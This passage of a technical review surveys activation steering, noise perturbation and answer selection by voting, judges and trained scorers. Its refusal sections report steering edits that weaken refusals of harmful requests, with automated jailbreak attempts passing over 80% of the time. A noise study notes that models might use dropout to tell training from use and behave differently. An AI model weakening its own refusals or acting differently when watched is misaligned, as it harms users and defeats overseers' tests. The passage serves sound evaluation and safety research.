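Some weak edits improved scores unrelated to the concept. Reversing the direction removed these gains or turned them into losses, so they came from the particular direction rather than from disturbing the model in general.

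The composite score is an average, so it can hide a serious change. If compliance with harmful requests rose by 55 percentage points and nothing else changed, the composite would be only 0.05. The ranking of methods also varied from one side effect to another. The task was to express a concept, so the comparison doesn't show that prompting is better at correcting wrong answers. There is a little evidence elsewhere that it is, since a short warning in the prompt helped one model more than STARS did on problems with unusual conditions.

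### Forecasting which behaviours will change

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, asked whether the side effects of steering can be predicted beforehand. They defined 67 behaviours, including thoroughness, empathy and the disclosure of uncertainty, and computed a steering vector for each in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. In each model, about 50 of the vectors reliably changed their target behaviour.

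To measure the side effects, the researchers applied each vector at five strengths to 96 prompts, which ranged from coding questions to borderline harmful requests. Another language model rated every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers used the slope of each rating against steering strength to measure the size and direction of the effect.

Depending on the model, between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours tested showed a statistically significant side effect, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the vector's full range of strengths, and the largest were more than a point. In the smallest model, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the rating for initiative by 1.09 points.

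About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern. Behaviours that go with longer, more elaborate replies, such as taking initiative and giving examples, rose together while terseness fell, or fell together while terseness rose. An edit meant to make a model reason more carefully could easily cause the same pattern.

The side effects were often asymmetric. Steering the smallest model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. When both effects in a pair were significant, they had opposite signs 18% to 26% of the time. The cosine between two steering vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't predict these differences. The cosine explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and its best refinement explained 23%.

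The researchers' own forecast for the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

r_j · (W v_i)

Here v_i is the steering vector, and W is a matrix that predicts the hidden state a few layers later from the state at the edited layer. The direction r_j predicts the rating for behaviour j from that later state. The formula is the overlap calculation above, except that it first applies W to the steering vector to estimate its effect at the later layer. The researchers fitted W and r_j to at most 2,039 unsteered replies per model.

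For the 10% of effects it forecast to be largest, the method predicted the direction correctly 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was less good at ranking effects, with a rank correlation of 0.27 to 0.39 between forecast and measured effects. The estimated ceiling, based on repeating the measurements, was 0.79 to 0.91.

The size of a side effect depended mainly on which behaviour was affected, since some behaviours shift easily whatever the experimenter steers. The affected behaviour alone explained 34% to 49% of the variation in size, and the steered one explained 5% to 15%. Ranking behaviours by their average sensitivity identified the largest side effects better than the forecast did, but learning those averages requires many of the steering experiments that forecasting is meant to avoid.

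These forecasts can suggest which behaviours to test first, but they can't replace the tests because they predict the wrong direction between a fifth and a third of the time. The language model's ratings are also uncertain. When one of the researchers rated replies for 15 of the behaviours, they agreed with the model closely enough to meet the team's preset standard for only four.

In one control experiment, random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This fits the small overlap expected of random directions, but the experiment was small and used a single random seed. It also used fixed directions, whereas methods that add random noise draw a new direction each time.

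### Refusals of harmful requests

A developer can weaken a model's refusals without intending to. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) studied two edits with harmless aims in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One edit makes the model refuse fewer harmless requests, and the other makes it produce valid JSON more often. Both worked; in Gemma-7B, for example, refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%, and the share of valid JSON rose from 69% to 81%.

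On average, both edits also made the models comply with more harmful requests. The increase was greater when the researchers added automated attempts to get around the refusals, and success rates then exceeded 80% in some cases. It is understandable that the first edit reduced refusals in general, but the JSON edit has no obvious connection with safety. Xiong and colleagues found that the change was concentrated in the first few words of a reply. Once a reply begins as an answer instead of a refusal, the model tends to keep answering.

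A developer who checked only the intended improvement would have missed the problem. Tests of knowledge or mathematics may not reveal it either, because they contain no harmful requests to refuse.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found that steering can either weaken or strengthen refusals. They tested vectors for traits such as openness and sycophancy in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Steering typically changed the success rate of plainly worded harmful requests by less than 15 percentage points. With adversarial wording, the success rate fell by as much as 50 points or rose by as much as 57. Within the Qwen family, larger models changed more than smaller ones.

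One explanation for the changes in refusals is that the steering vectors overlap with the model's refusal direction, which is the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. In five of the six models, the cosine between a steering vector and this direction explained at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects on adversarial requests. Removing the overlapping part of a vector also reduced its effect on refusals. In the smallest model, which has 3 billion parameters, the cosine explained almost none of this variation.

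Ong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In their 4-billion-parameter model, the correlation between this cosine and the effect on refusals was between 0.01 and 0.24, depending on how they computed it. The results may differ because of model size or because of the measurements. Ong and colleagues had a language model rate refusals of borderline requests, while Li and colleagues counted successful harmful requests with adversarial wording. For now, a small overlap with the refusal direction is not good evidence that an edit is safe, so the effect on refusals has to be measured directly.

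### A higher truth score from emptier answers

An edit can raise a truth score by making the model say less. "I have no comment" contains nothing false, so a model that always gives this reply scores 100% for truth but is useless.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, show how this complicates the results of inference-time intervention, which steers models towards true answers. They tested it on questions about common misconceptions and had two judge models decide whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative. These are the results for three of their six models:

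| Model | Version | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 7B | Unedited | 93.7% | 63.0% | 56.7% |
| Llama2 7B | Inference-time intervention | 95.7% | 54.9% | 50.9% |
| Llama3 8B | Unedited | 89.1% | 79.2% | 68.9% |
| Llama3 8B | Inference-time intervention | 94.9% | 72.4% | 68.1% |
| Gemma2 9B | Unedited | 85.3% | 73.2% | 58.5% |
| Gemma2 9B | Inference-time intervention | 86.1% | 90.9% | 77.0% |

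For both Llama models, the intervention raised the truth score without increasing the share of answers that were both truthful and informative. That share fell for Llama2 7B, but by not much more than the variation between test splits, so the fall may be partly chance. The result for Gemma2 9B shows that this problem is avoidable. The intervention raised the truth score in all six models, and in three of them the answers also became more informative.

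In Wang and colleagues' results for Llama2 7B, uninformative answers rose from 37.0% to 45.1% of answers, even though explicit refusals fell from 36.5% to 30.6%. Other kinds of empty answer must therefore have become more common. Wang and colleagues describe the problem as a rise in refusals, but searching for standard refusal phrases would have missed it.

IDEEA, a proposed alternative, has several directions for truthfulness and chooses among them according to the current hidden state. One version raised the share of Llama2 7B's answers that were both truthful and informative to 78.5%, but the truth score fell slightly, to 92.9%. Someone comparing only truth scores would therefore have chosen the less useful method.

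### Recovering in mid-answer

Some models partly undo an edit while it is still being applied. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, and steered them towards unrelated concepts at every token. They set the steering strength so that the models' first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average.

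In one case, researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B towards body positions while it answered the question about probability. The model began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. The second attempt scored 75, although it included an irrelevant reference to Snell's law, a rule from optics.

With steering, Llama-3.3-70B explicitly restarted in 7.4% of its answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. Each of the four smaller models improved on its first attempt in less than 1% of answers. None of the 7,892 answers without steering contained a restart. The count includes only restarts that the model announces, so unannounced recoveries may be more common. The five models also differ in training and design, so size may not explain the largest model's higher rate of improvement.

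The model can restart without detecting the edit, because its own off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart. When the researchers gave the off-topic beginnings of such answers to the same model without steering, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering. About 95% of the unsteered restarts improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered ones. Continued steering therefore makes the correction harder.

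The model's behaviour after a restart is harder to explain. The researchers scored how well the model stayed on topic under continued steering. It scored 8.7 when it started from nothing, 30.4 when it continued from on-topic text written without steering, and 54.5 when it continued from its own correction. On-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The wording of the correction may account for some of the rest, or something inside the model may be counteracting the steering.

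Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer 7.4% of the time, and 31.7% of the time with an added instruction to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. The share of restarts that succeeded hardly changed. Restarting more often could be useful against a harmful edit to the hidden states, but the model can't distinguish such an edit from one meant to correct its mistakes, and might resist both.

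### Noticing noise

Models can also detect random noise in their own activations. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They disturbed the activations for one sentence of a prompt with Gaussian noise or dropout, which sets random components to zero, then asked the model a multiple-choice question about the disturbance.

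When the prompt contained two sentences, every model could identify the disturbed one at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%. When shown one sentence and asked whether anything had disturbed it, no model said yes more than 12.6% of the time if nothing had. With the strongest noise that still left the models at least 95% accurate on simple comprehension questions, most said yes at least 95.9% of the time. They still rarely said yes when asked, for example, whether an English sentence was in French, so the noise was not simply making them say yes to everything.

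Two Qwen models could also distinguish noise from dropout to some extent without being shown any examples. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that some developers use dropout during training, so a model that recognises it might be able to distinguish training from ordinary use and behave differently in each.

These experiments resemble the noise methods for correcting answers more than any of the steering studies do, because the disturbance was random and brief. They show that noise can affect a model's output while leaving simple comprehension intact. But the models could only choose between fixed answers, so the experiments don't show whether noise changes the style, safety or honesty of a normal reply. The researchers also disturbed every layer across a whole sentence in their main tests, whereas NoisyCoconut adds noise to a single hidden state.

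### What to measure before and after

Someone who plans to use an edit should compare the model with and without it on more than the target task. These studies suggest measuring:

- compliance with harmful requests, in both plain and adversarial wording
- refusals of harmless requests
- the share of questions that get an informative answer, next to any score for truth or accuracy
- the length of replies, and how often the model repeats itself or starts again
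- fluency, relevance, and whether the reply stays in the language of the question
- obedience to formatting instructions
- knowledge and reasoning on unrelated tasks
- how much uncertainty the model expresses
- social bias

The test prompts should resemble those real users will send, including any in other languages, and the edit should be as strong as it will be in use. The report should list each result separately, since an average can hide a large change in refusals. If a gate controls when the edit is applied, the replies it changes are also worth examining separately, because the unchanged ones make any side effect look smaller.

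Each draw of random noise is a different edit, so a small average effect could hide a few draws that change a reply badly. Repeating each prompt with many draws would show how often this happens. A selector that scores only the final answer would not protect against these changes, because it could pick a reply that is correct but harmful in some other way.

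## Choosing among answers without an answer key

Noise, forced diversity and guided search can produce several different answers to one question, but a selector still has to pick one. This is much easier when the task has a checker.

### Tasks with a checker

A program can test a Sudoku grid against the rules, run code on a set of tests, or verify each step of a formal proof. The selector then returns any answer that passes, so one right rollout in a hundred is enough. If the checker makes no mistakes, accuracy equals pass@K. Real checkers can accept wrong answers, though. Code can pass its tests and fail on other inputs, and a valid formal proof may prove a slightly different statement from the one requested.

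*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) shows how much a checker helps and how reliable it has to be. Hou drew 32 answers to each of 512 grade-school maths questions from a one-billion-parameter model, then applied several selectors to the same answers. A perfect checker compared each answer with the key, and Hou made weaker versions by reversing some of its verdicts at random.

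| Selector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 77.2% |
| Checker with 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% |
| Majority vote, no checker | 45.5% |
| Checker with 30% of verdicts reversed | 28.7% |
| Check of the answer's format only | 21.3% |
| One answer at random | 20.9% |

A 10% error rate matters this much because wrong answers usually outnumber right ones. If 3 of the 32 answers are right, this checker accepts on average 2.7 right answers and 2.9 wrong ones, so a random pick from the accepted answers is right less than half the time. A vote among the accepted answers would often do better, because the right ones match each other and the wrong ones may not.

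### What a majority vote converges on

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, returns the most common answer among the rollouts and needs no checker. As the number of rollouts grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability the model gives it, so the vote converges on the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is correct.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 35% of its rollouts. In one case, a single wrong answer has a probability of 45%, and the other 20% goes to scattered errors. In another case, the model has no favourite error, and thirteen wrong answers have a probability of 5% each. The table gives the approximate chance that the vote returns the right answer:

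| Rollouts | One wrong answer at 45% | Thirteen wrong answers at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 25 | 29% | 97% |
| 100 | 13% | over 99.9% |
| 400 | 1% | over 99.9% |

The two cases differ only in how their errors are distributed. Single-run accuracy and pass@K are the same in both, and at least one of 25 rollouts is almost certain to be right.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, relate the number of rollouts to the gap Δ, which is the probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. If Δ is positive, the vote is right with probability at least 1 − δ when the number of rollouts n satisfies

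n ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / Δ²

For 95% reliability, δ is 0.05. The formula then gives 67 rollouts for a gap of 0.30, as in the second case, and about 2,400 for a gap of 0.05. The bound is conservative, since 25 rollouts give 97% reliability in the second case. If Δ is negative, as in the first case, extra rollouts make the vote less reliable.

A selector that always gives the right answer the highest score needs only one right rollout. If each rollout has a 35% chance of being right, seven are enough for 95% reliability in either case. Huang and colleagues prove that such a selector needs on the order of 1/Δ rollouts, compared with 1/Δ² for voting. But they assume reliable scores, which are hard to get without an answer key.

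A user can't determine the sign of Δ from the votes alone. After 400 rollouts in the first case, they would see a clear leader with about 45% of the votes and no indication that it was wrong.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide

Voting works best when wrong answers differ from one another. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that they differ less when a model reasons before answering. The study collected 74,944 answers by running eight open models eight times on each of 1,171 problems. The main comparison used Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, which can answer with or without a chain of reasoning. Because each model uses the same weights in both modes, differences in training can't explain the result.

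For each problem, Althoubi computed the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random are the same:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1)

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give a particular wrong answer a. If four of six wrong answers agree and the other two differ from everything else, C is 12/30, or 40%. The averages were higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons:

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
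|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 37.9% | 50.9% | 29.7% | 48.7% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 14.1% | 26.3% | 9.6% | 19.3% |
| AMC (competition maths) | 21.8% | 25.3% | 16.3% | 59.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond (four options) | 65.0% | 77.1% | 60.9% | 74.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 60.1% | 74.8% | 59.0% | 77.1% |

The two modes fail on different problems, and the problems that still fail with reasoning on could be the ones with a tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems where each mode gave at least two wrong answers. One of the ten comparisons had too few such problems. In the other nine, wrong answers still coincided more often with reasoning on, and the typical difference barely changed.

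This doesn't make voting less useful overall, because reasoning also leaves fewer questions on which voting is likely to fail. With reasoning, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. On MATH-500, voting recovered about a quarter of the available improvement for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. On problems where only a minority of answers were right, voting selected a right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for non-reasoning models. That difference fits the theory but could be due to chance.

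Althoubi then tried to improve on the plain vote by giving some answers more weight. The weights came from six kinds of signal, including token probabilities, answer length and hedging words, or from a trained combination of all six. Testing these seven methods on eight models and five benchmarks gave 280 comparisons. None showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. Without correction, only five reached the usual significance threshold, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

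The weights had little effect because they rarely changed the outcome. Weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of cases. Where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time, so a small benefit is possible. The study covers only eight answers per question, and it tested weighting all of them rather than discarding the least promising.

In the trained combination of six signals for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, a high probability for the answer's own tokens counted in favour of the answer with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on. Althoubi suggests that a chain of reasoning settles the answer before the model writes it, so the probability reflects how firmly the model has committed to it. The sign of this signal's weight describes what it adds to the other five, so it may not hold for the signal alone. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the weight was negative in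 both modes.

### When voting hurts most questions

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) studied voting on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond. Voting among 64 answers per question lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

These results are compatible because voting loses less accuracy on the questions it hurts than it gains on the questions it helps. Suppose a model gives the right answer 20% of the time on two questions, where a wrong answer is more common, and 45% of the time on a third, where the right answer is the most common. Voting takes accuracy on the first two to nearly 0% and on the third to nearly 100%. It hurts two of the three questions but raises average accuracy from 28% to 33%. Voting is therefore still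 the better choice for average accuracy, unless one can tell which questions it will hurt.

Bahuguna tested two gates meant to make that distinction without labels:

- **Agreement:** draw eight answers, return the leader if at least 75% agree, and otherwise vote with 64.
- **Entropy:** draw four answers, return the leader if the average uncertainty about each next token is low, and otherwise vote with 64.

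Neither gate changed accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points compared with always using 64 votes, partly because both branches of each gate return the winner of a vote. If six of eight answers agree, 64 answers will usually have the same winner. The agreement gate did reduce computation, using 29% to 37% fewer answers on average.

High agreement was also a poor sign of correctness on these questions. When at least 75% of all the answers agreed, the leading answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Llama's figure was lower than its figure for questions with little agreement, but it comes from only 35 questions, and the model is barely better than guessing. Bahuguna does not explain why agreement failed. Althoubi proposes concentrated errors as the cause, but Bahuguna's two models were not reasoning models.

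The entropy gate has a clearer fault. A typical response had about 600 tokens, only one of which was the answer, so averaging entropy over all of them mostly measures how predictable the prose is.

### Confidence

Measuring confidence at the answer itself avoids that fault, but it does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. When one of Qwen's answers disagreed with the majority, the model typically still gave it odds of more than 700 million to one over the next option. Across all questions, 82.0% of right answers had a large margin, compared with 76.2% of wrong ones. When Bahuguna compared right and wrong answers to the same question, the difference disappeared.

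A selector needs the second kind of comparison, between answers to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two questions that have ten answers each. For the easy question, nine answers are right and all ten have a confidence of 1. For the hard question, one answer is right and all ten have a confidence of 0. When the answers to both questions are pooled, a right answer outranks a wrong one 90% of the time, counting ties as half. But the scores can't help a selector choose among the answers to either question.

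In tests with five models and four measures of confidence, Zhou and colleagues found that every measure was better at identifying questions a model could answer than at distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, the measures distinguished right from wrong answers at close to chance. Information about difficulty appeared early in a response, and the weaker information about correctness appeared mostly near the end.

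The method used the early signal to decide how many answers to generate and the late signal to weight the votes. It reached 79.5% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for voting with 256 answers, while generating 82% fewer tokens. Most of the benefit was the saved computation, and the gain from weighting varied by model.

Even a good confidence score may not change the result of a vote. If four wrong answers agree with a confidence of 1 each and one right answer has a confidence of 2, the weighted vote still goes to the wrong answer by 4 to 2. Returning the most confident answer would work here, but it would lose voting's protection against one confident mistake.

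A model can also be more confident in answers that are less likely to be right. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) asked a 1.7-billion-parameter model for the probability that each of its own answers was true. The quarter of answers with the highest ratings were right 32.1% of the time, compared with 35.4% for all answers. Searches that optimise a model's own score have the same weakness.

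Other results are more favourable to confidence weighting. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence improved voting among 16 answers from GPT-4.1-nano on eight classification tasks. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that, among models with nearly equal single-run accuracy, weighted voting helped more when training had also rewarded well-calibrated confidence. Confidence weighting therefore assumes that a model's scores distinguish answers to the same question, an assumption that needs testing for each model and task.

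### Model judges

A language model can also judge the candidates by reading and ranking them. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) compared judging with voting on 81,390 fixed sets of eight candidates. The candidates were answers to 16,278 questions, mostly multiple-choice.

Voting picked the right answer 63.8% of the time, and taking the judge's top choice did so 69.0% of the time. Combining them worked best, at about 70.9%. The combined rule gives each candidate a weight that falls with its rank, then adds up the weights for each answer. Suppose there are eight candidates, weighted by the squares from 64 down to 1. Two candidates with the right answer, in first and third place, total 64 + 36 = 100. They beat five candidates that share a wrong answer in the last five places, which total 25 + 16 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 55.

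The benefit depended on how often the model produced the right answer. The judge's top choice beat the vote by 7.9 percentage points when between 12.5% and 62.5% of a question's candidates were right, but lost to it by 3.2 points when more than 62.5% were right. When right answers were very rare, the judge ranked them below wrong ones more often than not. Taking its top choice still helped when less than 12.5% of candidates were right, partly because a vote can hardly ever select the right answer on those questions.

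The judge's lead over voting also shrank as the candidate sets grew. It was 13.5 points with two candidates, where a vote is no better than a random pick, and had disappeared by 16 candidates.

Ji and colleagues generated the candidates in a way that may make judging look more useful than it would be with ordinary samples. They asked the model to consider a different answer option in each prompt, which probably made the candidates more varied. They also collected extra candidates for difficult questions so that the sets would contain both right and wrong answers.

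Judging depends on the judge spotting errors the generator made. In sets where right answers were in the minority, the judge ranked a right candidate above a wrong one 68.4% of the time when it saw the reasoning and the answer, and 65.4% of the time when it saw only the answers. Much of the ranking may therefore come from the judge's own assessment of the answer. If so, a judge that shares the generator's misconceptions would favour the same mistakes.

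### Trained scorers

A trained scorer learns from labelled examples to give right answers higher scores. The halting head of a recursive reasoner is one such scorer, and the usual one for language models is a reward model. Picking the highest-scoring answer can fail even if right answers score higher on average.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain why. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. The highest of n scores from a bell curve is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n), so the spread matters more as n grows. If right answers have the higher mean but wrong ones have the wider spread, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about

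n* = exp[ (μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)² ]

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7. If the larger standard deviation is 1.25 instead, n* is about 3,000. The formula is approximate, especially for small n, but it shows that a small change in spread can determine whether extra rollouts help or hurt.

Yano and colleagues examined the scores that real reward models gave to large collections of maths and programming answers. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, and in some cases accuracy rose and then fell as the number of candidates increased. They also propose a stopping rule that needs no labels. It fits two bell curves to the scores and stops early if the lower curve is wide enough for more candidates to reduce accuracy. The rule assumes that the higher curve belongs to the right answers, so it would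 fail on a question where a common mistake scores well.

A scorer can also use the votes as one of its inputs. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, trained a small ranker on five features, including the answer's share of the votes, its length, and how similar the reasoning was in the rollouts that reached it. With 99 answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on two sets of factual questions was 6.8% to 8.0% higher than with voting, and accuracy on MATH-500 was 3.6% higher. These are relative gains, so a rise from 50% to 54% would count as 8%.

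The ranker worked fairly well when the researchers trained it on one set of factual questions and tested it on the other, but much worse when they trained it on factual questions and tested it on mathematics. Using a trained scorer on questions without an answer key therefore requires similar questions that have one.

### What perturbation can add

Perturbation could help a vote by spreading the probability of a common wrong answer over many others. In the first voting example, the right answer has a probability of 35% and the leading wrong answer 45%. Suppose a perturbation moves 15 percentage points from that wrong answer to many different wrong answers. The right answer stays at 35%, but the leading wrong answer falls to 30%, so the right answer's chance of winning a vote of 100 rollouts rises from about 13% to 73%.

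Renaming a Sudoku's digits may have worked partly in this way for Ren and Liu. But changing the input can also break up right answers. Althoubi cites a test by Ding in which shuffling multiple-choice options cut the majority answer's accuracy from 50% to 29%.

More variety alone does not help the vote. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, tested a small model trained with a modified version of Coconut. The model did the first few steps of a maths problem either in hidden states or in text, then wrote the rest 100 times with random sampling:

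| Initial steps | Pass@100, text | Pass@100, hidden states | Vote, text | Vote, hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.17% | 82.34% | 44.12% | 44.20% |
| 3 | 48.30% | 75.74% | 42.71% | 39.95% |
| 5 | 44.05% | 69.07% | 43.59% | 39.42% |

With one initial step, hidden-state reasoning raised pass@100 by 20 points but did not change the vote's accuracy. More steps made the vote less accurate. The extra right answers were too rare to win the vote, and some may have been reached by chance after faulty reasoning. After one hidden step, the 100 attempts at a problem produced an average of 28 different final answers, compared with 9 after one step in text. The text version always used the same wording for its initial steps, so sampling those steps as well might have narrowed the gap in pass@100.

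Perturbation might also help by testing how stable an answer is, which is why *NoisyCoconut* requires noisy runs to agree. But a wrong answer can be stable too. After experiments with resting Sudoku failures, Shi and colleagues warn against using resistance to perturbation as a sign of correctness.

Language models can also be consistently wrong when a question is reworded. Bahuguna cites work by Zhang and colleagues, who reworded financial questions without changing their meaning and gave them to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. For 60% of the errors, the models were at least 80% consistent across the wordings. Similar hidden states don't guarantee a correct answer either. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026), the similarity between an agent's hidden states in repeated runs did not distinguish questions it usually got right from those it consistently got wrong.

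Stability still gives some information about whether an answer is right. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that small amounts of noise changed the hidden states more, on average, in runs that ended with a wrong answer. This comparison covers many questions, so it may only show that runs on easy questions are both more stable and more often right.

Competing answers to the same question give a selector more useful evidence. Bahuguna cites a study by Iwase and colleagues that cut off each chain of reasoning partway and had the model write the rest again. In all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the model repeated its original answer more often when that answer was right than when it was wrong. Ranking chains by how often their answers were repeated had a 54% to 80% chance of placing a right chain above a wrong one for the same problem. The study did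 not perturb the hidden states, so whether adding noise to them would work as well remains open.

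## Measuring whether an intervention helps without an answer key

Deciding whether to use a perturbation is easier than selecting the right answer to each question, because the decision depends only on the perturbation's average effect over many questions. Measuring that average still requires some labels, but often far fewer than a full answer key.

### Rescues minus regressions

An experimenter runs the model on N questions with and without the intervention and compares the two final answers to each question. If every question has one right answer, a changed answer is a rescue, a regression, or a switch from one wrong answer to another. Only rescues and regressions alter the number of right answers, so

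change in accuracy = (rescues − regressions) / N

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, write the same quantity as a product:

change in accuracy = share of answers changed × (rescue share − regression share)

The rescue and regression shares are fractions of the changed answers. Anyone can compute the share of answers changed, but the other two terms need labels. Suppose an intervention changes 120 of 1,000 answers:

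| Case | Rescues | Regressions | Wrong to wrong | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 70 | 20 | 30 | +5 points |
| Harmful | 20 | 70 | 30 | −5 points |

Someone without an answer key sees 120 changed answers in both cases. From that count, they can tell only that the effect lies between −12 points, if every change is a regression, and +12 points, if every change is a rescue. Running more unlabelled questions doesn't narrow this range, because the share of changed answers settles near 12% in either case.

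### What label-free estimates assume

To get a direction from unlabelled data, an experimenter has to assume something about which of the two answers tends to be right:

| Signal used in place of labels | Added assumption |
|---|---|
| Agreement among rollouts | Agreement is equally good evidence of a right answer with and without the intervention |
| Confidence or halting score | The edit does not change how a given score relates to correctness |
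| Majority vote as the answer key | The errors in the vote do not favour either version |
| Judge model | The judge makes the same errors on both versions' answers |
| Labels chosen for their consistency | The most consistent set of labels is the correct one |

A vote can converge on a wrong answer, and using it as an answer key is especially misleading if it comes from the unperturbed model. If the key is that model's own answers, the unperturbed model scores 100% and the perturbed model scores 88% in both the helpful and harmful cases, and all 70 rescues count as errors.

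*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves a general version of this for yes-or-no tasks. If several classifiers are right on every item a judge gets right, and also on some others, scoring them against the judge's labels ranks them in the reverse order of their true accuracy, because each additional right answer disagrees with the judge.

A judge that usually agrees with the true labels can still rank two versions of a model incorrectly. If it agrees a fraction r of the time, its estimate of each version's accuracy can be off by up to 1 − r in either direction. In the worst case, a judge with 85% agreement could therefore misorder versions whose true accuracies differ by up to 30 percentage points. To guarantee the correct order for versions 5 points apart, agreement would have to exceed 97.5%.

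Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct a judge's score. (This is not the group that developed STARS.) If the judge accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, a model with true accuracy θ gets an expected score of

aθ + b(1 − θ)

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, a true accuracy of 60% gives a score of 66%, and 65% gives 69%. The judge thus shows only 3 points of a 5-point gain. Solving for θ recovers the accuracy:

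θ = (score − b) / (a − b)

This correction needs labelled answers to measure a and b, and the measured values must hold for the new answers. Lee and colleagues allow the share of right answers to differ between the labelled and new sets, but not the judge's error rates. An intervention could break this condition by making wrong answers more persuasive. If it lowers the true accuracy from 60% to 55% but raises b from 0.3 to 0.4, the judge's score rises from 66% to 67.5%. An experimenter therefore has to measure the error rates separately with the intervention on.

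*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most existing evaluation pipelines treat a judge's output as the truth or apply only informal corrections.

Another approach looks for consistency in the model's own judgements. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) search for a set of labels that do not contradict one another, each of which the model can predict from the others. On mathematical correctness and common misconceptions, training on these labels worked as well as training on the true ones.

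The researchers then built a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. Their method did no better than guessing, because the model had no reason to connect "better" with the sun. The method depends on the model already having a clear concept of what it is judging, and the researchers needed true labels to find out when it did.

### Labelling only the changed answers

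An unchanged answer doesn't affect the change in accuracy, whether it is right or wrong. We can therefore calculate the exact change on these 1,000 questions by labelling only the 120 whose answers changed, which is 12% of the labelling a full answer key would require.

A random sample of the changes costs even less. Score each rescue as +1, each regression as −1 and each switch between wrong answers as 0. In the helpful case, the 120 scores have an average of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.76. If an expert labels 60 of them, the standard error of the average is

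(0.76 / √60) × √(60 / 119) = 0.070

The second factor is included because only half of the changes remain unlabelled. The answer changed on 12% of all questions, so the standard error for the change in accuracy is 0.84 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is about ±1.6 points.

If the expert instead draws 60 questions from all 1,000, only about seven of them will have a changed answer. The margin is then about ±7 points, which is too wide to distinguish a 5-point gain from no gain. Reaching ±1.6 points this way would take about 560 labels.

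These margins apply only to the 1,000 test questions. If those questions are a sample of what users will ask, random sampling adds uncertainty. The margin for users' questions is about ±2.5 points with 60 labelled changes, and still ±1.8 points even with all 120 labelled.

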